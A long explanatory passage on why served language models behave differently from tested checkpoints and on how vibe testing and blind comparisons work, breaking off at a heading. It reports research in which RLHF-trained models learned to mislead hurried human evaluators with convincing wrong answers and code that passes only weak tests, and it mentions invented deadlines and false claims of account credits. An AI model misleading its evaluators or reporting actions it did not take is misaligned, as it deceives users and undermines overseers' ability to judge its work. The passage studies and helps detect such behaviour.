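At temperature T, the server raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1.0, the less likely one drops to about 2.5% at 0.6. Olmo 3 will therefore produce unlikely tokens more often when a host serves it at 1.0 than it did in its developers' main benchmarks. Many servers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p.

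Responses drift off topic, contain odd words or go wrong partway through a long calculation when the temperature is too high, and become repetitive and nearly identical when it is too low. A low limit on response length cuts answers off, and benchmarks usually mark those answers wrong.

Mistakes in how a model is served are common. After Moonshot AI released its K2 Thinking model, users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these to wrong sampling settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

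The safest practice is to log the settings that the server applied, because some servers override or ignore those in the request. A developer can also check the settings by sending one prompt 1,000 times and counting how often each token comes first. If a token should have a 10% chance of being chosen, it should come first about 100 times.

### Differences between training and serving software

Even with the same weights, prompt and settings, two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, and programs and chips differ in the order they use. The problem has received most attention in reinforcement learning, where developers usually have a fast inference engine write the responses and a separate training engine compute the updates. *FP8-RL*, a January 2026 paper on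 low-precision training, links this mismatch to unstable runs and even collapse, and lists several remedies, such as giving less weight to tokens on which the engines disagree.

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the training and inference engines mainly to BF16 rounding. When they sampled responses in one engine and calculated their probabilities in the other, the gap grew with the length of the response. Switching both engines to FP16 made it about 24 times smaller. They also describe a "deployment gap", which arises because training improves the probabilities that the training engine computes, but users get responses from the inference engine. Only one of the training methods they tested stayed stable in BF16. It peaked at 34% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 39% in FP16. The BF16 run also learned more slowly, so the deployment gap may not explain the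 whole difference.

Rounding seems to do much less harm after training than during it. Qi and colleagues ran the same small model in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit precision, and its scores on two mathematics competitions differed by at most about 2.5 points, with no format consistently ahead. A large drop in the served model's scores is therefore more likely to have another cause than ordinary rounding.

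Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts they use. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two engines agreed closely on an ordinary model, but on a mixture-of-experts model they occasionally disagreed sharply about a single token. The ratio of the two probabilities can hide such a disagreement. If the training engine gives a token probability p, then

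ratio = 1 + (1 − p) × (e^ε − 1)

where ε is the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), between the engines. For an ε of 1, the ratio is 1.86 when p is 0.5 but only 1.02 when p is 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of ε hardly depended on p, so log-odds are a fairer basis for comparing engines across confident and uncertain tokens.

A growing mismatch can also be an early sign of trouble during training. In the runs that later collapsed, Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow until one engine gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0.

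### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in time.

On 5 August, Anthropic's service began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service spread its load sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Someone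 who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up messages, so some users had a consistently worse model while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached the last platform on 18 September.

Starting on 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers sometimes caused models to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

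The remaining fault involved the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the TPUs. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the server sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, where it should always choose that token, and they added a workaround. The underlying cause was that the model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4006 are tied in BF16, a 16-bit format, because both values round to 0.4004, but they are not tied in 32 bits. When operations ranked different tokens first, the top token could disappear from the list of candidates.

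In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and engineers removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary, but the workaround had been hiding a different bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the server used a method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes (numbers of requests processed together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k step and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

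Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the bug there. The company then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a trial on a small group before full deployment) did not reveal the faults in time. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change the final answer that a benchmark scores. The small share of affected requests also made the faults harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, an average score falls by at most 0.8 points, which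 is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points on a 500-question test with a score around 80%. An evaluation that doesn't go through the public routing system can't detect misrouting.

Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mixture of symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which is easy to run and would probably have caught the Thai words early.

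### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a later wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. There was no fault in the weights or in Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses Claude.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. People complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, though most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic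 restored the higher default on 7 April.

On 26 March, a change to the handling of long histories introduced a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can see why it made its previous edits. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to reduce the computation needed to resume the session. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the bug deleted even the reasoning from the current task. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The constant deletions also prevented the service from reusing stored computation, which is probably why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

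The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are normal for some people. The programmer Simon Willison counted 11 sessions that he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). To expose the bug, a test would have to leave a session idle past the limit, resume it for several turns and inspect the history in each request.

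On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. The instruction had gone through several weeks of internal testing without lowering scores on the chosen evaluations. During an investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

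Staff did not initially reproduce any of these problems in their own use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to staff running different builds (versions) of the program. Anthropic says that an internal experiment and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and that the display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested public builds. But it promises that more employees will use the exact public build, so the difference in builds was probably part of the problem.

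Users can sometimes collect stronger evidence than their impressions. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the change she measured fits the three causes.

### Testing a served model from outside

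Someone who uses a model through another company's servers usually can't inspect the weights, the prompt or the sampling code. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the responses. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several responses to each and calculates

distance = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

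Each term is an average over pairs of responses to the same prompt. The simplest useful measure of similarity counts the positions at which two responses match. If reference responses match each other at 20% of positions, the service's responses match each other at 30%, and mixed pairs match at 18%, the distance is 0.14. If both sets come from the same model and settings, the expected distance is zero. The tester then checks whether chance alone could plausibly produce a distance that large.

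The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or a watermark, using about 10 responses to each of 25 prompts. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It also detected fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven services failed, meaning that their outputs differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and their responses to the same prompt were unusually alike. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that the company did not see the results before publication. The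 results are now old, and a failed test shows that a service is different without showing that it is worse. The measured distance between outputs correlated moderately with differences in accuracy on a coding benchmark.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", which resell access to models under the official names. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

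Honest hosts of the same open model can also get different results. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports surprising differences between hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, even when each host's score was averaged over 32 runs. Moonshot AI (2025), in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, says it published a test of hosts that serve Kimi K2 because of similar inconsistency. One version of the test, described in EvalScope's guide *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

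With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI published a broader set of checks, each aimed at a particular kind of fault.

| Check | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|
| Sampling parameters | The server does not enforce the required settings |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Broken handling of images, found in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Wrong preparation of images before they reach the model |
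| AIME 2025 (mathematics with long answers) | Cache bugs and precision loss that short answers hide |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in an invalid format |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | Problems that appear over a complete coding task |

The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other hosts do worse. But it gives hosts early access to new models for testing and works with the developers of serving software to fix the causes of bad results. Hosts can also run the published checks themselves to verify a bad result.

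### An order of diagnosis

When a model does well in training but badly in service, the developer should first check that the same script scored it both times. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. If the scoring is the same, the developer should move on to the other checks, starting with the easiest.

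1. Compare the complete prompts, including the system prompt, the history and all markers. If the served model improves when it receives the evaluation prompt as raw text, the fault is in how the server builds prompts.
2. Compare the token IDs, the numbers that the model actually receives. Two prompts can look the same on screen but contain different tokens, for example if one server treats a marker as a special token and another splits it into ordinary characters.
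3. Match the settings, including temperature, top-p, length limit and reasoning effort. Confirm which weights, adapter and precision the server has loaded.
4. Give both systems the same prompt and the same fixed response, and compare the probability of each token in it.

Small differences in both directions probably come from rounding. Large differences on nearly every prompt suggest the wrong weights, a missing adapter or heavy quantisation. If a few tokens differ sharply and the rest agree, likely causes are different expert selection in a mixture-of-experts model and a faulty calculation on one kind of hardware.

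If the probabilities agree but the responses are still bad, the server may be picking tokens incorrectly, as happened with Anthropic's top-k bug. Counting the tokens the server chooses over many repeated requests can reveal this kind of fault. Finding intermittent faults requires repeating the same comparison on each group of servers, on each type of hardware and at several batch sizes.

O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* points out that many commercial services hide token probabilities, so their customers have to stop at the third step or use a test based on responses, such as the one by Gao and colleagues. A developer with full access can also compare probabilities and token choices. If these match, along with the prompts, tokens and settings, the served model is the one that was tested, and the bad behaviour was already in the checkpoint before release.

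## How vibe testing is done and what it catches

In vibe testing, a person tries to find bad behaviour in a checkpoint before release by using the model, with prompts and criteria they choose themselves. Itzhak and colleagues give an example from the website Tom's Guide, in which a reviewer had models explain a concept through cooking to people with no technical background, and judged the answers partly by how intuitive and familiar they felt. An engineer could just as reasonably prefer a different answer.

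### What people do when they vibe test

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through posts on sites such as X and Reddit, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered the relevant question, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. These mismatches seem to be occasional, though. On a seven-point scale of how closely their impressions match published scores, half chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 7. Nearly all the volunteers had a technical background, so the figures may not hold for ordinary users.

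The most common method was trying tasks from one's own work (73.5%), followed by comparing the responses of different models (65%). About 45% deliberately gave vague instructions, and 39% ran the same prompt more than once. Correctness was the most common criterion, at 92%, compared with 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with the person's own work, so vibe testing is about more than style. Only 10% kept a consistent set of prompts for new models, while 51% improvised. Improvising probably turns up more surprises, but makes it hard to tell whether a new model is worse or the questions were harder.

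The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete prompt or task, and give a qualitative judgement. The team used two language models, which it had chosen by vibe testing, to pick out the individual tests, and researchers checked the results. The team selected the comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what testers do but not how often.

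Itzhak and colleagues used these two sources to identify seven ways testers vary the prompt. A tester can change the type of task, its difficulty, the real-life setting, the role or audience, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how strict its constraints are, and whether it comes with material such as a document or code. Another eleven entries describe how testers compare and judge responses. Besides the familiar criteria, these include how tiring a response is to read, whether the model resists attempts to steer it, how it handles a vague request, and how much its answers vary between runs.

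### When personal prompts change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues automated the adaptation of prompts and criteria to find out whether the freedom to adapt them affects the result. They described four programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and weighted the qualities each would care about. A language model then rewrote benchmark coding problems as each person might phrase them. One original problem is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner also asks for readable code with a short explanation before each block, while the advanced developer asks for the final code and a very brief note.

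Two models answered each version, and two or three judge models compared the answers from that person's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won outright. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named model won on 100 short Python problems, with the original prompts and then the personalised ones.

| Models compared | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced |
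|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 3 → 77 | 1 → 55 | 8 → 43 | 91 → 58 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 9 → 94 | 16 → 77 | 63 → 97 | 88 → 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | 48 → 93 | 53 → 90 | 48 → 97 | 66 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 54 → 54 | 62 → 67 | 53 → 62 | 38 → 54 |

The preferred model clearly changed in five of the 16 combinations: for the beginner and the intermediate learner in both GPT-5.1 comparisons, and for the advanced developer in the Qwen comparison. Three roughly even results also became wins of at least 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Rewording the prompts without personalizing them mostly left the results unchanged. Adding only one to three words, such as "simple", raised GPT-5.1's share for the beginner from 3% to 16%, so length alone does not explain the shift either.

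When Itzhak and colleagues read the responses, they found that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor. So the judges preferred GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner when the prompt didn't mention explanations, and usually preferred GPT-5.1 when the prompt asked for explanations. A correctness test would have shown almost no difference between the two models. If two correct answers count as a tie, about 94% of the comparisons on the original prompts were ties.

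The judge models chose the same winner 78% of the time on average. Their kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B also judged contests in which they competed. Excluding those votes lowers GPT-5.1's share for the advanced developer on personalised prompts from 58% to 40%, which changes the winner, but the reversal for the beginner remains.

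Six graduate students checked the judge models on 32 comparisons. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the judges 89% of the time, although the team had picked items on which at least two judges agreed. On the personalised prompts, those figures fell to 40% and 50%, but there were only eight such items, and some students admitted to skimming the longer answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive. Every reversal depends on personalised prompts, so human raters have not yet confirmed any of them.

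The experiment also covers only coding problems with a single question and answer, and the researchers wrote the four main user descriptions themselves. A test on 25 problems used two profiles based on real people's public posts and videos, and the results moved in similar directions. It seems safe to conclude that the choice of prompts can change which model a judge prefers, but the sizes of the shifts are much less certain.

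### Why open-ended use finds what fixed tests miss

The automated version leaves out most of what a person does in a session, because it uses a single question and criteria chosen beforehand. A person who sees something odd can pursue it. Suppose a support assistant promises a refund within 48 hours and the tester doesn't remember any such rule. The tester can ask where the figure comes from, change the amount, or start a new conversation, and may know within five minutes whether the model invents deadlines. An offline evaluation would score the same response and go on to the next question.

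Some behaviour only appears over many turns. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 55% of the model's conversations with itself ended in loops about being unable to conclude, though each reply could look sensible by itself.

Repetition across responses also can't be detected from a single response. Someone who reads 30 responses has a 99.8% chance of seeing a phrase in at least three of them if the model uses it in 30% of its responses, but only about a 2% chance if the model uses it in 2%. A judge model that scores one response at a time can't detect this repetition and may even reward the phrase, as happened with the goblins in ChatGPT.

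People also work out what they want while they read a model's outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine industry practitioners marked a language model's outputs good or bad. The model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and a tool called EvalGen used the marks to choose automatic checks that agreed with them. The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs but discovered those criteria through marking, which the paper calls criteria drift.

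Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of error, and also changed their minds about what an existing criterion meant. For example, two began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when unsure whether "Nike" should count if the tweet had only "#Nike".

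Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. The study was small, but its task was far simpler than judging a conversation, so criteria for tone or helpfulness probably drift more. Participants who relaxed a criterion from "all" to "most" may have been correcting it sensibly, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. One participant twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. A tester can partly correct for these problems by judging the early responses again at the end, using the final criteria.

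### Who tests, and with what guidance

OpenAI's testers work from the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. They are supposed to know it well enough to judge by feel whether a response is helpful, respectful and in line with its values. They try to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI doesn't say how many people do this or for how many hours.

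In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI has hundreds of signals to check before a release, only a few of which are vibe testers' impressions. He says that models often have something slightly wrong that is very hard to pin down. Testers can end up trying to talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad.

Staff impressions have also begun to appear in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, included what the company called a "new, largely qualitative section". The model was not on general sale, so most outsiders couldn't form their own impressions. *Section 7*, a summary of that section, describes it as a collection of observations from employees in various roles, which Anthropic offers as illustration and not as evidence. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page from the same set of summaries,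 staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the card came out.

The impressions were of a model that behaved more like a collaborator than an assistant, held strong opinions and wrote densely. Anthropic also gave the model access to its employees' internal chat messages about it and had it describe its own habits. It wrote that its mistakes had "moved from obvious to subtle". A model's summary of office conversation is weak evidence, but if the remark is right, testers will find fewer mistakes in quick sessions than they used to and will need to know the subject well.

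Companies that build products on other developers' models also rely on vibe tests. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who do such work, and 12 of them start with a vibe check. Only three could explain at all clearly what they do during one. A designer of a creative writing assistant gave one of the clearest accounts. The designer ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud to hear whether they sounded like a real person, and gave each a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but still described the result as based on vibes.

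Two others used their impressions to build more formal evaluations. A data scientist tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses with different models, system prompts and temperatures for users to rate. A researcher at an education company kept a list of qualities that had made him like or dislike a response, and gave it to a language model as criteria for scoring responses. He found the model's scores less useful than the passages it picked out, and he made the final decision himself.

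### A session on a support assistant

Suppose an internet provider has fine-tuned a model on old support chats about bills, router faults and cancellations. A tester who knows the company's rules has an afternoon to try it. The tester uses the system prompt and settings that customers will get, and keeps the current assistant open for comparison. The plan has 30 prompts, counting one long conversation as a single prompt.

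| Part of the session | Prompts | Responses | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 10 | 10 | Errors against the company's rules, length, opening and closing phrases |
| Untrained tasks | 10 | 10 | Anything the current assistant does better; the wording of any refusal |
| Pushback | 6 | 18 | Who was right, and after which message the model changed its answer |
| A 20-turn conversation | 1 | 20 | The turn at which the model first breaks each instruction |
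| Repeated runs | 3, ten times each | 30 | The number of runs with the fault |

This comes to 88 responses. At a minute each, reading them takes about an hour and a half, or three hours if the tester also reads the current assistant's responses to the same prompts.

The prompts for trained tasks should be recent customer questions, with the spelling mistakes and missing details left in. The replies show whether the model answers correctly and in a suitable tone. They can also show that it has picked up habits from the old chats and uses them where they no longer make sense. A human agent could truthfully write "I've credited your account", but a model with no access to the billing system might write it too because the phrase appears in its training examples.

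The untrained tasks are requests that a customer might reasonably make but that the old chats rarely covered, such as writing to a landlord for permission to drill a hole for a cable, or splitting a bill between three flatmates. These tasks can reveal lost abilities and a support style that appears where it doesn't belong, such as a letter to the landlord that ends by offering further help with broadband. They should include a request that the model ought to refuse, such as getting into a neighbour's wifi, and a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a process that is slowing down the connection.

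For pushback, the tester objects twice to the model's first answer, so each prompt produces three responses. In three of the six cases, the customer is wrong; for example, they insist on a 60-day refund period when the rule is 30 days. In the other three, the customer is right and the model has made a mistake, which the tester may have to add by editing the model's previous answer. A model that always gives way would get three of the six right, as would one that never does, so the tester needs both kinds of case to see whether the model responds differently to correct and incorrect objections.

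In the long conversation, the tester gives the model details early on that it will need later. The customer asks for answers under 50 words at turn 1, mentions at turn 3 that restarting the router didn't help, and corrects the router's name at turn 8. Around turn 12, the customer asks about something else. At turn 18, a good assistant should still keep its answers under 50 words, refer to the right router, and avoid suggesting another restart. Recording turn numbers helps because a failure at turn 4 probably has a different cause from one at turn 18.

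Running the same prompt several times shows whether a fault is a one-off. A fault that occurs in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. A tester could repeat three prompts in this way, such as an ordinary task the model was trained on, a borderline request that it might refuse, and the prompt that produced the strangest response earlier in the session. Each run needs a new conversation, or the model will see its previous answer.

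The tester should leave the list to investigate whenever something looks wrong, and should set aside perhaps an hour for this. It helps to write down the first reaction in plain words ("this sounds fed up with me") before trying to explain it, then copy out the words that caused it. Each note should include the full prompt and response, the checkpoint and the settings. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams often collect results but can't improve the product, because they can't tell whether a failure comes from the prompt, the system that looks up documents or the model. With a complete record, someone else can repeat the failure and change one part at a time to find the cause.

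### What testers typically find

People often notice a changed tone first, since it affects every response. Tone was the main concern of some of OpenAI's expert testers in the GPT-4o update. Sometimes people form a more general impression, and according to Lambert, many programmers in May 2025 still considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of its hallucinations and odd behaviour. Verbal tics take more reading to notice, unless the tester already knows which ones to look for, as OpenAI's employees did with the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5.

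A word count measures how long a response is, but not whether the extra words are useful. According to judge models, GPT-OSS-20B's tutor-like answers suited a beginner but annoyed an expert. Testers can reasonably treat their own fatigue as a clue that responses are too long, because if someone paid to read them starts to skim, customers probably will too.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals" among its qualitative observations, even though the model generally did as well as or better than its predecessor in the evaluations of harmful requests and related areas. This is the closest documented example to needless refusals in a recent system card, though it concerns how the model refuses. A test that records only whether the model refused would score a short refusal and a four-paragraph one the same.

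Testers see models forget instructions mainly in long sessions. They should check what the server sent before blaming the training, since Claude Code's forgetfulness in spring 2026 came from a software bug. Itzhak and colleagues classify complaints that a model "ignored constraints" or was hard to steer as friction, one of their eleven criteria for judging responses.

Misread intent is the hardest of these to judge, because the tester has to know what the user meant. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed someone who works on a voice interface for cars and has users think aloud while they try it. Sometimes the model does something only loosely related to the request, and the engineers in the room think it is a bug, but the user is delighted that the system did just what they wanted.

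## Where vibe testing misleads and how to check an impression

A tester who prefers a new model after an afternoon with it may be right, but the prompts may have happened to favor that model, or the tester may have expected the newer model to be better. Hiding which model wrote each response keeps that expectation from affecting the comparison, and counting the preferences helps the tester estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

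### Blind comparison and the sign test

In a blind side-by-side comparison, the tester sees two responses to the same prompt, one from each model, with the models' names hidden. A colleague or a short script generates the responses beforehand with the same settings, deletes anything that names the model, and decides at random which response goes on the left. The order is random because some readers favour whichever response they read first. The tester records a preference or a tie for each pair and learns the names only at the end.

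If the tester had no real preference between the models, each choice would be like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often coin tosses would give a result at least as lopsided as the real one. The probability that one model wins at least k of n pairs is

P(at least k wins) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. For 14 wins in 20 pairs, this is 60,460 / 1,048,576, or 5.8%. A result of 14 to 6 for the other model would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice as large, about 0.12. For 15 wins in 20 it is about 0.04. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so 15 wins would pass and 14 would not, although one pair hardly changes the evidence.

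Small comparisons also miss many real preferences. The last two columns give the chance of a significant result when the tester really prefers the new model in 60% or 70% of pairs.

| Pairs, without ties | Wins needed | Two-sided p-value | Chance of success, true preference 60% | Chance of success, true preference 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.02 | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.04 | 13% | 42% |
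| 50 | 33 | 0.03 | 24% | 78% |
| 100 | 61 | 0.04 | 46% | 98% |

A result of 14 wins in 20 doesn't show that the models are equally good, because 20 pairs are too few to reliably detect a modest preference. A tester needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference. Even a significant result from a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the preference's size, since 15 wins in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%.

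The calculation leaves out ties, so if 8 of 20 pairs are ties, the new model needs 10 of the remaining 12. It also assumes that each pair is a separate piece of evidence. Twenty pairs of responses to one prompt mostly show which model handles that prompt better. The tester should fix the number of pairs in advance, because someone who keeps going until the p-value drops below 0.05 will too often reach that threshold by luck. Testing many traits also makes lucky results more likely. With ten unrelated traits and 20 pairs for each, the chance that at least one reaches 15 to 5 by luck is about a third.

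Hiding the models' names may not make a comparison blind if the tester knows how each model writes. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier on traits such as humour and the use of bold type. It could tell Llama-3-70B's responses from those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time. An experienced tester may be just as accurate. One check is to have the tester guess which model wrote each response before learning the names. If the guesses are mostly right, the comparison was not really blind and is worth repeating with people who don't know either model.

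### Persuasive wrong answers

A blind comparison doesn't help when a wrong response is more convincing than a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this becomes more common after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward based on people's judgements.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model built from people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on the public website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated human reviewers, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in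 a pilot study.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge responses to 250 questions per task. None of the judges knew whether a response came from before or after RLHF. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. Their approval of the responses rose after RLHF in all three experiments, while the share of correct responses barely changed. The table also shows how often the judges accepted wrong responses, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

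| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong responses accepted before RLHF | Wrong responses accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after it, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

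The evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. The experiment is therefore a better guide to hurried testing than to careful review. The models were small and date from 2023, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems. But the 2026 rubric experiments found a similar pattern with model judges, whose share of false credits rose during training.

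Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a vibe tester accepts 90% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Total approval is about 70%. If further training makes the wrong answers more convincing and the tester now accepts 65% of them, approval rises to 80%. The tester would report a clear improvement, although the model is still right only 60% of the time.

The tester can check claims by including questions with known answers, opening the source behind a quotation and reading the text around it, or comparing a promised refund with the company's rules. The surrounding text matters because the models in the experiment sometimes picked misleading fragments from a real passage. Code needs tests with awkward inputs, such as empty lists and very large numbers. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests that an evaluator had written. One such program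 passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

It also helps to mark correctness and appeal separately, and to mark correctness only after checking it. The tester can then report that one model is more pleasant to use without treating this as a sign that it is more accurate.

### When testers and users want different things

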